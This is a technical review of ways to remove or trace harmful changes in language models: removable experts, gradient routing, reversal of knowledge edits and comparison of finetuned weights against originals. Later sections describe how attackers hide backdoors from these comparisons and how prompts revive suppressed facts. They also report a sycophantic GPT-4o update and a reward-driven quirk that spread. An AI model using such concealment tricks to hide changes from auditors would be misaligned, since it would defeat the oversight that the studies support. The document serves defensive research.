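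The number of layers lost therefore depends on which slice contained the deleted example. With four slices, deleting from slice 4 leaves three of the four layers active, and deleting from slice 1 leaves none. The average across the four slices is 1.5 layers. S³T reduces this loss by training copies on different orders of the slices. If a second copy learned them in reverse, the developer could switch to whichever copy kept more layers, and the average would rise to 2.5. However, the developer has to train and store both copies, and would still have to retrain if one deletion fell in slice 1 and another in slice 4, because each copy would lose all its layers.

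### Letting a data owner withdraw

*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies the same principle to organisations that want to contribute to a language model without handing over their data. Each owner trains an *expert*, a module of the larger model, on its own computers and shares only the resulting weights. The developer combines the experts with a public model. If an owner withdraws, the developer can leave that expert out.

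The owners train their experts separately, so removing one does not leave the others dependent on a missing component, as removing an early adapter from a chain would. But if a developer trains the other experts, or the *router* that chooses between experts, after the experts are combined and before one is removed, some of the removed expert's influence may remain.

Data held in a separate expert can still leak while the expert is in use. In one test, *FlexOlmo* gave the model the first 32 tokens of documents from a mathematics dataset and checked whether it continued with the original text. With the mathematics expert included, it did so for 0.7% of documents, compared with 1.6% for a dense model trained on the same data. The paper chose this dataset because its expert had seen the data three times, which made memorisation more likely. It acknowledges that any model containing weights trained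 on private data may reveal a little of that data.

Running several experts also takes more computation. With three experts active, a version that added mathematics and code experts to a 7-billion-parameter public model needed about 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary dense model of that size. Sharded models, layered adapters and separate experts all add this kind of overhead from the start, even if no one requests a deletion.

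### Effects that have left the model

A rollback changes the model's future behavior, but it does not undo actions people have already taken on its answers, or retract emails and code that an agent has already sent. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so even a few days' exposure meant a great many conversations. The rollback did not reverse any impulsive decisions users had made on the model's advice.

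If an assistant saves notes about its users, a rolled-back model may still read notes that the faulty version wrote, which can carry the effect into later conversations. OpenAI found that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Copies of the training data can also survive. Abdullah X removed the deleted examples from the data used for replay, but notes that this does not erase them from backups, caches or old checkpoints. A model later trained on one of those copies could learn the same thing again.

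Other models may have learned from the faulty one, as happened with a harmless habit at OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators later traced the habit to the reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins.

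The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. Developers often use a model's own answers as training examples, which can reinforce a quirk and pass it on to the next model. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then, GPT-5.5 had started training on data that mentioned goblins often. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to discourage this. Restoring an older version of GPT-5.4 would have had no effect on GPT-5.5.

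OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin" because the word is distinctive. A simple filter for related animals would still have made mistakes, since most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Sycophancy or a false claim about a medicine contains no distinctive word to search for. To find such outputs in a later model's training data, a developer would need to have labelled every output with the model version and adapters that produced it. The developer could then exclude everything from the faulty period, or at least list which later models had learned from it and need testing.

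## Deleting removable experts and memory units

Removing an adapter or an expert deletes its parameters, but the rest of the model may hold the same knowledge. One study from October 2026 stored new facts in separate units and deleted them almost perfectly. Another from the same month tried to move knowledge that a trained model already had, but much of it did not move.

### Removing single facts

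Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, gave a frozen Qwen model with 3 billion parameters a bank of small memory units, which are unrelated to the hashed Engram tables. Each unit stores one fact and has a key computed from the question that the fact answers. For a question q, the model compares its representation e(q) with every key c and gives unit a the weight

$$p_a = \mathrm{softmax}_a\!\left(\frac{\cos(e(q),\,c_a)}{T}\right)$$

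where a smaller T lets the best match dominate. The deletion test used facts from TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, split into facts to delete and facts to keep.

| | Recall of facts to delete | Recall of facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before storing any facts | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| After storing both sets | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| After removing the first set's units | 0.01 | 0.97 |

These conditions were favourable because the model did not know the facts beforehand and its own weights stayed frozen, so only the units could learn them. Siavoshian and colleagues still caution that removing a unit does not prove that all related information is unrecoverable. For example, another unit might hold a fact from which the model could work out the deleted one.

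Separate units also stored facts more reliably than one shared adapter. With a fixed amount of training, the adapter recalled every fact when given 20 but only 39% when given 150, while the bank of separate units recalled all 150. The bank uses about 220 KiB per fact, roughly 250 times as much as Li's override maps.

Siavoshian and colleagues then built a second bank that had to choose both the right fact and the right version for the date. For example, a user might prefer Boston until March and Seattle afterwards. The bank had a unit for each version of a fact and received the current time as a set of numbers. It chose the right subject for 73% of questions, the right version for 42%, and both for only 22%. Giving it shuffled times did not make it worse. After an operator deletes a false update, the model may also need to return the earlier value, and this bank could not reliably choose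 between values.

Deletion also affected the remaining items more in the second bank. The model no longer recalled the deleted items, but its accuracy on the remaining versions shifted by up to 4.4 percentage points. The softmax gives every unit some weight, so a deleted unit may have contributed a little to answers about other facts.

### Moving existing knowledge into new experts

Most of what a model knows is spread through weights that also serve other purposes. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to gather one kind of knowledge from a finished model into removable parts. Their method, developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory, is called REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts).

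REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward networks and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of three models in the study, has 40 layers with 256 experts each. For every token, a layer uses eight of these and one shared expert that is always active. REX has four steps:

1. **Copying.** REX counts how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two counts. It then shrinks the weights of the originals to between 30% and 70% of their size.
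2. **Separate training.** Hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text can update only the original ones. The router learns from both. On general text the new experts are unavailable, so the original experts have to manage without them.
3. **Steering.** Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and other text elsewhere.
4. **Removal and cleanup.** The developer deletes the new experts and treats the remaining weights with a conventional unlearning method.

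One of the steering penalties depends on z, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts:

$$L = \begin{cases}\lambda_h \max(0,\ \tau_h - z) & \text{on hazardous text}\\ \lambda_s \max(0,\ z - \tau_s) & \text{on general text}\end{cases}$$

For Qwen, τ_h is 0.75 and τ_s is 0.02, so the penalty is zero when the new experts receive at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. The constants λ_h and λ_s set the strength of the penalty.

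The word "relocating" can mislead. Jin and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity knowledge on three models. In four of these six cases, including both with Qwen, they set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so the experts remained copies of the originals with a little added noise, and training on hazardous text changed only the router. In those cases, the separation came from copying the experts, redirecting the hazardous text to the copies, and letting the originals forget.

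The main measure was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Guessing gives 25%. After the whole procedure, the Qwen model scored 80.8% with the new experts attached and 32.4% without them, a difference of 48.4 points. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the difference was 2.9 points.

The total loss of general knowledge was larger because the steps before removal had already caused some of it. The original model scored 82.4% on MMLU and the final one 77.2%. More than half of this drop came from biology and health questions, which make up 15% of the test. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on these questions and from 81.7% to 79.0% on the rest. REX therefore also removed a good deal of legitimate biology knowledge.

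### What removal leaves behind

Deleting the experts was not enough by itself. Jin and colleagues measured the effect of removal and cleanup separately, using WMDP-Bio:

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX without the cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cleanup of the original model, without REX | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
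| REX with the cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |

Without the cleanup, the Qwen model still answered 62.9% of the questions after losing its new experts. Some of the knowledge remained in the original experts, and some was in the attention layers and shared experts, which REX freezes during relocation.

The cleanup uses RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains the model so that hazardous text produces an internal state close to a fixed random direction, while general text produces nearly the same state as before. By these scores alone, RMU accounted for most of the reduction. It lowered the Qwen model's score by 41.6 points without REX, and adding REX lowered it by another 9.2 points.

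The 48.4-point difference is so large because it compares two versions of a model after the cleanup. Before the cleanup, deleting the new experts lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. If two parts of a model can both answer a question, removing one has little effect until the cleanup disables the other. The new experts were enough to restore nearly all of the knowledge, but other parts of the model had also held it.

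The new experts held more of what the score measures than other experts did. When Jin and colleagues removed them from the Intern-S2 model, before any cleanup, its score fell from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts instead lowered it to an average of 78.9% over five random choices.

They also tested which parts of the method mattered. After removal, the Intern-S2 model was at 68.4% when they had only restricted the updates, and at 64.3% with the full method, which also steers the router and makes the new experts unavailable on general text. Each version was trained only once, so the four-point gap is only modest evidence that the extra steps help.

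### Relearning after deletion

The case for removal is stronger when the model is trained further. Jin and colleagues finetuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding life-science examples. A Qwen model treated only with RMU, the strongest of nine existing methods on that model, rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on WMDP-Bio, close to the original model's score. The REX model rose from 32.4% to 42.8%.

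The finetuning data contained little or no biology, so the RMU model probably recovered knowledge that RMU had suppressed rather than erased. A low score immediately after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a harmful write is gone.

The figure of 42.8% depends on a particular order of events. Jin and colleagues reattached the new experts before finetuning and removed them again afterwards. The router kept sending text related to biology to those experts, so much of what the model relearned went into them and left with them. When they finetuned the model without reattaching the experts, it recovered much more:

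| WMDP-Bio after finetuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.0% | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Cleanup only | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| REX, finetuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| REX, finetuned with them and then stripped of them | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

On Qwen and Intern-S2, finetuning without the experts returned each model's score to within half a point of its level after removal alone (62.9% and 64.3%). Finetuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the effect of the removal. The match could be partly a coincidence, since scores recovered less on the Gemma model and the cybersecurity tests.

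Anyone who downloads the public version and finetunes it has no removable experts to attach, so 63.0% is the more relevant figure for them. That figure may be too low for a determined attacker, who would train on biology deliberately. The operator of a model that keeps learning, however, can keep the experts, attach them for each round of training and remove them before each release. Jin and colleagues tested one such round.

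### Gradient routing and missing labels

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rule that certain data may update only certain parameters. For each training example, the developer supplies a mask, a set of numbers that multiply the gradients as they flow back through the network. A mask value of zero stops the example from changing the weights behind that point. All parts of the model can still contribute to its output.

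Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing in a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate, which adds extra neurons to a model, sends the learning from chosen data to them, and deletes them after training. They trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict the fifth that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When every forest story was labelled, a new model trained without those stories resisted relearning best. But when some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of this ability than training without the labelled stories did, although it also made the model worse at predicting other stories.

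Cloud and colleagues explain the result by *absorption*. The extra neurons learn about forests from the labelled stories. When an unlabelled forest story arrives, those neurons are active and already help to predict it, so the error is smaller and the rest of the model learns less about forests from it. Deleting the neurons then removes some of what the model would have learned from the unlabelled stories.

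Absorption requires the removable part to be active on unlabelled data. The same experiment included DEMix, which has one expert for labelled forest stories and another for everything else, and runs only one at a time. The general expert learned from all the unlabelled forest stories, so deleting the forest expert achieved nothing unless every story had a label.

Results were less clear in a larger model. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed the learning from 20 virus-related words, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to specific neurons. Deleting those neurons harmed the model's prediction of ordinary text slightly more than its prediction of virology text. Virology prediction became the worse affected only after a short repair on ordinary text and a relearning test on two virology documents. The prediction error was then 0.18 above its original level on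 virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and measured what happens when labels are missing. Their version, *selective gradient masking*, reserves some attention heads and neurons for the hazardous subject and sorts the data into three groups:

| Data | Reserved parameters while processing it | Parameters that learn from it |
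|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Active | Reserved only |
| Labelled safe | Switched off | All others |
| Unlabelled | Active | All |

In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories and treated Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of these numbers *leakage*:

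$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

If a developer filters out only the labelled text, the model learns normally from the rest, so the leakage is 1. For the largest model in this experiment, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage also fell as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

A wrong label can do more damage than a missing one. If a hazardous document is labelled "safe", the reserved parameters are switched off while the model learns from it, so they cannot absorb any of its content. REX has the same weakness, because it makes the new experts unavailable on general text. The leakage figures cover only errors that put hazardous text in the unlabelled group. Documents that a classifier cannot label confidently should therefore stay unlabelled rather than be labelled safe.

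Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it on the subject. The masked model needed 350 training steps to reach the level of an ordinary model. A model trained on Wikipedia without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science also needed 350, while a model treated with RMU needed 50. The masked model performed only slightly below normal on general text, equivalent to losing about 5% of its training compute, so it did not relearn more slowly merely because it was worse overall.

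In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that gives each of several subjects its own module. It has worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They measure what remains of a removed subject as the fraction of normal training that would give the same performance. This fraction would not reach zero even for a model that had never seen the subject, because general language skills help with any text. With half of the data unlabelled, it was 0.60 for their method and 0.85 for both filtering and a separate LoRA adapter per subject. With complete labels, the LoRA adapters did about as well as the modules. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later instruction training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

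### Harmful writes without labels

All of these methods start with examples of what the developer may want to remove. For REX on Qwen, these came to 164 million training tokens of hazardous biology text and 7 million of cybersecurity text. After release, a harmful write usually arrives unlabeled among useful ones. If a model learns from 10,000 unlabeled documents in a week and three of them contain a false claim about a medicine, no mask will send those three to a removable part of the model.

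Absorption doesn't solve this problem, because a removable part first has to learn from labelled examples of the same kind. An operator could label known types of attack in advance and hope that the part also absorbs similar ones. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* by training models with a monitor that caught only some of the unwanted behaviour. Removing the adapter that had learned from the flagged cases often removed the unflagged behaviour too. But they found only weak evidence that absorption was the reason, and they warn that the method can fail when learning from the flagged cases doesn't carry over to the others. A new kind of harm, or a backdoor with an unfamiliar trigger, may have nothing in common with the flagged examples.

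A subject label would not be precise enough either. A medical module would hold both the true statements about a medicine and the false one, so deleting it would remove them all.

Labels added after training are less useful. Once an investigation has identified the three documents, the operator could in principle use them to move the false claim into new experts, as REX does with biology. But three documents are very little text for training a router, and even with a large collection, REX left much of the targeted knowledge outside the new experts. If the operator also kept a checkpoint and the other training data, replaying the training without the three documents would be a more dependable repair.

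### Compartments by source or user

An operator may not know whether a document is harmful, but usually knows where it came from. If each source has its own compartment, the operator can assign a document when it arrives without having to judge whether it is harmful. This also avoids the gap that made DEMix fail, because every document has a source and none has to go into a general expert by default.

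*FlexOlmo* shows how to keep such compartments strictly separate. Each data owner starts with two copies of the public model's feed-forward layers, freezes one copy along with the shared attention layers, and trains the other on the private data. The frozen copy is a common reference point that lets experts work together even though they never trained together. Each expert has its own row of the router, which anyone removing the expert also removes. Unless someone has trained the combined model further, this leaves no residue of the kind REX had to clean up.

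This strictness rules out absorption, which works by letting unlabelled data update the whole model. An operator with complete source labels can give up absorption and get a guarantee instead.

Compartments would also help to locate a harmful write. Suppose a model has 64 of them and starts to repeat a false claim. If only one compartment holds the claim, the operator can find it in six tests by switching off half of the compartments, asking the question again, and continuing to halve the group that could hold it. If two compartments hold the claim, switching off either one changes nothing, just as removing REX's new experts had a limited effect while the originals still held the same knowledge. The operator should then test each compartment with all the others off. This takes 64 tests but finds every compartment that can produce the claim by itself. Neither search would reliably find a fault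 that needs several compartments together.

The tests also assume that the model works normally with any combination of compartments attached. Roland and colleagues found that this was true for their modules, but that LoRA adapters for different subjects generally got worse when several were attached at once. The modules had been part of the model since the start of its training, which is not possible for a module for a source that appears after release.

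A source is a poor substitute for a harm label when it mixes good and bad material. If a forum supplied the 10,000 documents, deleting its compartment would remove the false claim along with everything the model learned from the other 9,997. The operator could recover most of what was learned from those by retraining the compartment without the three bad documents, as with sharded training, but would first have to find them. With smaller compartments, such as one for each source and week, each deletion loses less, but each compartment has less to learn from and the model costs more to run. *FlexOlmo* used seven datasets to stand in for closed data, each covering a whole domain such as news or code, and its models had up to 37 billion parameters. Experts of that kind suit a publisher or a hospital better than a single web page.

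As with shards, an attacker who controls several sources can weaken this protection. If the same claim appears on five sites, it ends up in five compartments, and deleting one compartment leaves the claim in the other four.

Giving each user a separate compartment, as Li's system does, limits harm more tightly but also confines useful corrections to that user. Once the operator copies a correction into a part of the model that everyone uses, any harm in it can spread to other users. The operator has a natural chance to check each proposed fact against outside evidence before copying it. If the operator also stores each shared fact in its own unit and records which user supplied it, the operator can later delete the shared copy as well as the original.

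## Tracing and reversing edits in dense weights

Compartments reduce accuracy or require more computation or storage, which is easier to justify if harmful changes to dense weights are too diffuse to audit. Bulut's LLM reviewer caught most backdoors in full finetunes when it had the original model for comparison, which casts some doubt on that premise. In a harder test, the auditor has only the altered model, without a log or a clean copy of the changed weights, and doesn't know which fact changed.

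Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, set up this test with *knowledge edits*, calculated weight changes that replace one fact with another. An edit might change the model's completion of "The chancellor of Germany is" from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. Their main experiments used ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward matrix in a middle layer:

$$W' = W + u\,v^{\top}$$

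Here u and v are vectors, so the change has rank one. Its effect depends on only one direction in the input and shifts the output along one direction. It may alter every number in the matrix, but the two vectors describe it completely.

A dense edit of this kind therefore takes little storage to log. In Llama 3 8B, the matrix has about 59 million numbers and takes up 117 MB at two bytes each, while u and v together take up about 37 KB. An operator who kept u and v could subtract the edit, apart from rounding errors and the effects of later edits calculated on top of it. Youssef and colleagues studied what an auditor can do without those records.

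### Naming the inserted answer

Their first method, EditScope, is meant to identify the answer that an edit inserted. The model always receives the same input, five new, meaningless tokens, and only its weights change. During training, the method puts one edited matrix after another into the model and adjusts other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the answer that each matrix was edited to give. The auditor then puts in the suspect matrix and reads the output.

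Youssef and colleagues trained EditScope on 600 edited matrices covering 20 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Across four models and two versions of ROME, it named the inserted answer for 88.5% to 99.7% of new edits. For 11 kinds of fact absent from the training data, accuracy was still 85.5% to 99.7%.

The method works because ROME makes the model far more confident in the new answer than in an ordinary fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* found that in GPT2-XL, the average probability of the original answer was 0.045 before editing, while that of the inserted answer was 0.87 afterwards. Edits are much harder to trace when the editing method avoids this overconfidence. EditScope identified more than 99% of the answers inserted by MEND, but at most 3% of those inserted by AlphaEdit, which limits how strongly an edit stands out.

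If EditScope outputs "Belgium", the auditor has the inserted answer but still has to find out whose citizenship or which company's headquarters the edit changed. Youssef and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the kind of fact that was edited from the edited matrix. It was right 92% to 99% of the time when choosing between two kinds, but with 30 kinds its accuracy fell to 65% on GPT2-XL and 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for a baseline.

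*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes how an auditor who has the weights from before and after an edit can identify its subject. Editing methods such as MEMIT build their updates from the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name, and this state depends little on the surrounding words. The auditor can therefore put candidate names into a generic sentence and check which ones produce a state that matches the update. This search is similar to hashing a list of candidate phrases to find the trigger of a changed Engram row.

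EditScope also depends on a clean copy more than the test suggests. All its training matrices came from editing the original model, so whoever trains it needs the original. A publisher could train EditScope once and share it with auditors. But anyone who still has the original matrix can subtract it from the suspect matrix to get the edit directly.

Like any reading of the weights alone, EditScope also cannot tell a legitimate update from a harmful one.

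### Dropping the strongest components

The second method tries to undo the edit, and needs neither training nor a clean copy. It uses the *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix as a sum of components. Each component links one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value σ gives its strength. The method sorts the components from strongest to weakest, drops the first k and keeps the rest:

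$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{reversed}} = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Suppose a matrix stores two facts, one in each column, and an edit adds 9 to the first:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{reversed}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The components of W′ have strengths 10 and 2. Dropping the stronger one removes the edit and leaves the second fact unchanged, but the first entry becomes 0, not 1, because the dropped component also contained the original value. With a logged slot, the operator would copy back the 1.

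A weaker edit causes a worse problem. If the edit adds only 0.5, the strengths are 1.5 and 2, so dropping the stronger component deletes the harmless fact and keeps the edit.

Youssef and colleagues tested the method on 310 ROME edits per model. They counted an original answer as recovered if the model's next token matched the one it had predicted before the edit.

| Model | Components dropped | Original answer recovered | Inserted answer still given |
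|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing the edit was easier than recovering the old answer. On GPT-J, the inserted answer disappeared in nearly 98% of cases, but in about 18% the model gave a third answer. Some of these were close to the original, such as "footballer" for "soccer player", but others were not. GPT2-XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia, the edit moved it to Venezuela, and after the reversal the model placed it in Mexico.

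The procedure seems to preserve the model's general abilities. On six language tests, edited Llama models performed about as well after losing 15 components as they did before.

The table uses the best k for each model, which Youssef and colleagues found by comparing the results with the original answers. An auditor without the original model could not make that comparison, and a wrong choice of k can greatly reduce the share of answers recovered. Dropping one component recovered 87% of the answers in GPT2-XL but only 5% in Llama 3. For GPT2-XL models edited with MEND, dropping one component worked best, recovering 74%, while dropping three recovered 20%.

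### Many edits and quieter edits

ROME makes one concentrated change, which is the easiest case. MEMIT and AlphaEdit spread their changes over five matrices. Youssef and colleagues applied the same reversal to all the changed matrices, first after one edit, then after 1,000 edits made together, and finally after 1,000 edits made in successive batches of 100. These are the best recovery rates they report for each case:

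| Editing method and model | One edit | 1,000 together | 1,000 in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | – | – | 81% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59% | 59% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% | 67% | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 47% | 49% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% | 63% | 62% |

Recovery fell surprisingly little as the number of edits rose. But reversing even one edit required removing more of each matrix than with ROME. In Llama 3, the best result for a single AlphaEdit edit required dropping 2,162 of 4,096 components, compared with 15 for a ROME edit. As in the small example with the weaker edit, the change no longer stood out, so the method also had to remove much that the edit had not changed.

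Dropping components also removes good edits along with bad ones. Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of reversal as a reference on models with 100 edits. Of the edits they wanted to keep, only 4% to 52% still produced the edited model's prediction afterwards, depending on the model and editing method. Dropping components is therefore closer to a full rollback than a selective one, though it needs no saved checkpoint and is only approximate.

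### Why the old answer is still there

Deleting part of an edited matrix can bring back the fact that the edit replaced. *One Mask to Rule Them All* argues that this happens because ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. Other parts of the model still hold the fact, but it no longer reaches the output because later attention layers concentrate on an unusually strong signal from the edited matrix. When the paper's sparse mask blocked the weights responsible during editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%.

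An edited model can be made to give its old answers without any change to its weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 vectors to place in front of a question. They used 1,000 edited facts with known original answers for training and 1,000 others for testing. Across three models and five editing methods, the prefix made the edited model's top prediction match the original model's for 80% of the test facts. With a prefix of ordinary text, which anyone could type, the figure was 49%.

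Some of this gain may come from better recall in general, because Baser and colleagues found that their approach also raised recall in unedited models by 54% relative to normal prompting. The results still matter for repairs, because an operator might correct a false claim in dense weights with another edit. If that edit only suppresses the claim, a different prompt could bring it back. By contrast, restoring a slot's old contents removes the values that were written.

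### Traces of narrow finetuning

Knowledge edits are deliberate, compact changes, while ordinary finetuning changes many matrices at once. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), which studied how to detect edited facts, left finetuning to future work. But finetuning can also leave a readable trace, at least when all the training data is about one subject.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared finetuned models with their originals on text that had nothing to do with the finetuning. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text and recorded the internal state h halfway through the layers, at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference:

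$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{finetuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

This average pointed towards the subject of the training data, whereas it would have been close to zero if finetuning had no effect on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues translated the average into words. They also added an enlarged copy of it to the model's state while the model was writing. When they did this to a model finetuned on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks.

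They tested 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a game about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An LLM investigator received the translated words and sample outputs, and could ask each model and its original five questions. It identified at least the broad subject of the finetuning for 91% of the models. An investigator without the traces did so for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions.

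Identifying the subject is easier than finding the fault. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the answer "cake baking" counted as a success, but the investigator with the traces gave a detailed and mostly correct description for only 30% of the models.

### What mixing in ordinary data does

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by always favouring cake-related words, even at the start of an unrelated text. When they removed the direction of the trace from the models' internal states, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the finetuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

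Adding unrelated text to the training data should therefore weaken the trace, and it did. The false-fact models had learned from 40,000 documents, and adding as few as 4,000 documents of web text made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts of both, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded the mark for identifying the broad subject. Some models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the effect.

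Later studies complicate this result. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models deliberately given known quirks. Mixing in chat data only partly removed the traces. The traces were most prominent in the model with false beliefs about baking, and mixing in chat data made that model's internal states look less natural than before. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained the same quirks into models in seven ways, varying the data, the training objective and the stage at which the quirk was added. It concluded that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a quirk.

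A model that learns from its users is closer to the mixed case. If three of 10,000 training documents contain a false claim about a medicine, training on them should not make the model favour that claim on unrelated text. This kind of comparison would probably reveal a week of training on one propaganda site, but not a few poisoned documents in a varied stream.

### Hiding a change from the comparison

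An attacker can also remove the trace on purpose. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, mostly by full finetuning, and compared three ways of reading the changes. The first used internal states, following Minder and colleagues. The second, from *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), listed the tokens that finetuning most often makes more likely on ordinary text. The third subtracted the original weights from the finetuned ones and translated the strongest directions of the difference into tokens.

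*Diff Mining* did as well as any other method on the basic backdoors. But when the training also penalised the model for differing from the original on inputs without the trigger, both methods that rely on ordinary text ranked the words that would have revealed the backdoor far lower. The same training would probably defeat Bulut's output comparison.

The weight comparison was mostly unaffected. Its best version also accounted for how later layers change a direction before it reaches the output, which work on Li's optimised memory rows and Bulut's adapters showed was necessary. In 11 of 12 settings, a token naming the backdoor's behaviour was among the top ten. Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose the target words in advance to calculate this, so the result shows that the evidence is in the weights, but not that an auditor would recognise it.

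Attackers can also evade the weight comparison. An attacker can renumber the neurons in a feed-forward layer and rearrange the connected weights to match. The model's outputs stay the same, but subtracting the two files gives large differences everywhere. Training only the matrices that read from the model's internal state, and leaving those that write to it unchanged, also hides the backdoor. No method resisted every attempt at concealment. As with adapters, an operator who runs the training has less reason to worry about these tricks.

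Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searched the weights for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls. A phrase may therefore stand out in the weights simply because it was common in the training data.

### Broad changes in disposition

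Most of these changes have a theme, a trigger or a single answer that an auditor can name, but flattery and a tendency to hide mistakes do not. The closest cases to these traits in Minder and colleagues' study are the six models that were trained on harmful advice and became more generally misaligned. The investigator reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six from the traces alone. Broad chat training, which shapes a model's whole manner, left little or no detectable trace.

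Other comparison methods can detect some dispositions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) learns a common dictionary of internal patterns for two models and looks for patterns that only one of them has. This unsupervised search found patterns linked to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and to American exceptionalism in a Llama model. Both corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter that makes a model describe its own weight change in words. The adapter was trained on rank-one changes but could also describe changes to all the weights, although the hidden behaviours were still single topics with a trigger phrase.

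There is less evidence about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares the effects of training with the differences between repeated runs of the same training, which most such studies do not do. It describes the evidence on reinforcement learning as less settled, and cites a finding that rewarding automatically checkable answers produces weight changes that are close to rank one. If that holds more widely, these changes are less diffuse than they look. But even a compact change can mix useful skills with bad habits, and decomposing it would not necessarily separate them.

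No one appears to have published a test in which they removed a disposition learned through reinforcement learning or long finetuning, did so in dense weights without using a checkpoint, and kept the rest of what the model had learned. OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's sycophancy by returning to an earlier version. Ward and colleagues removed unwanted behaviour that models had learned from rewards, but they had set aside an adapter for it before training.
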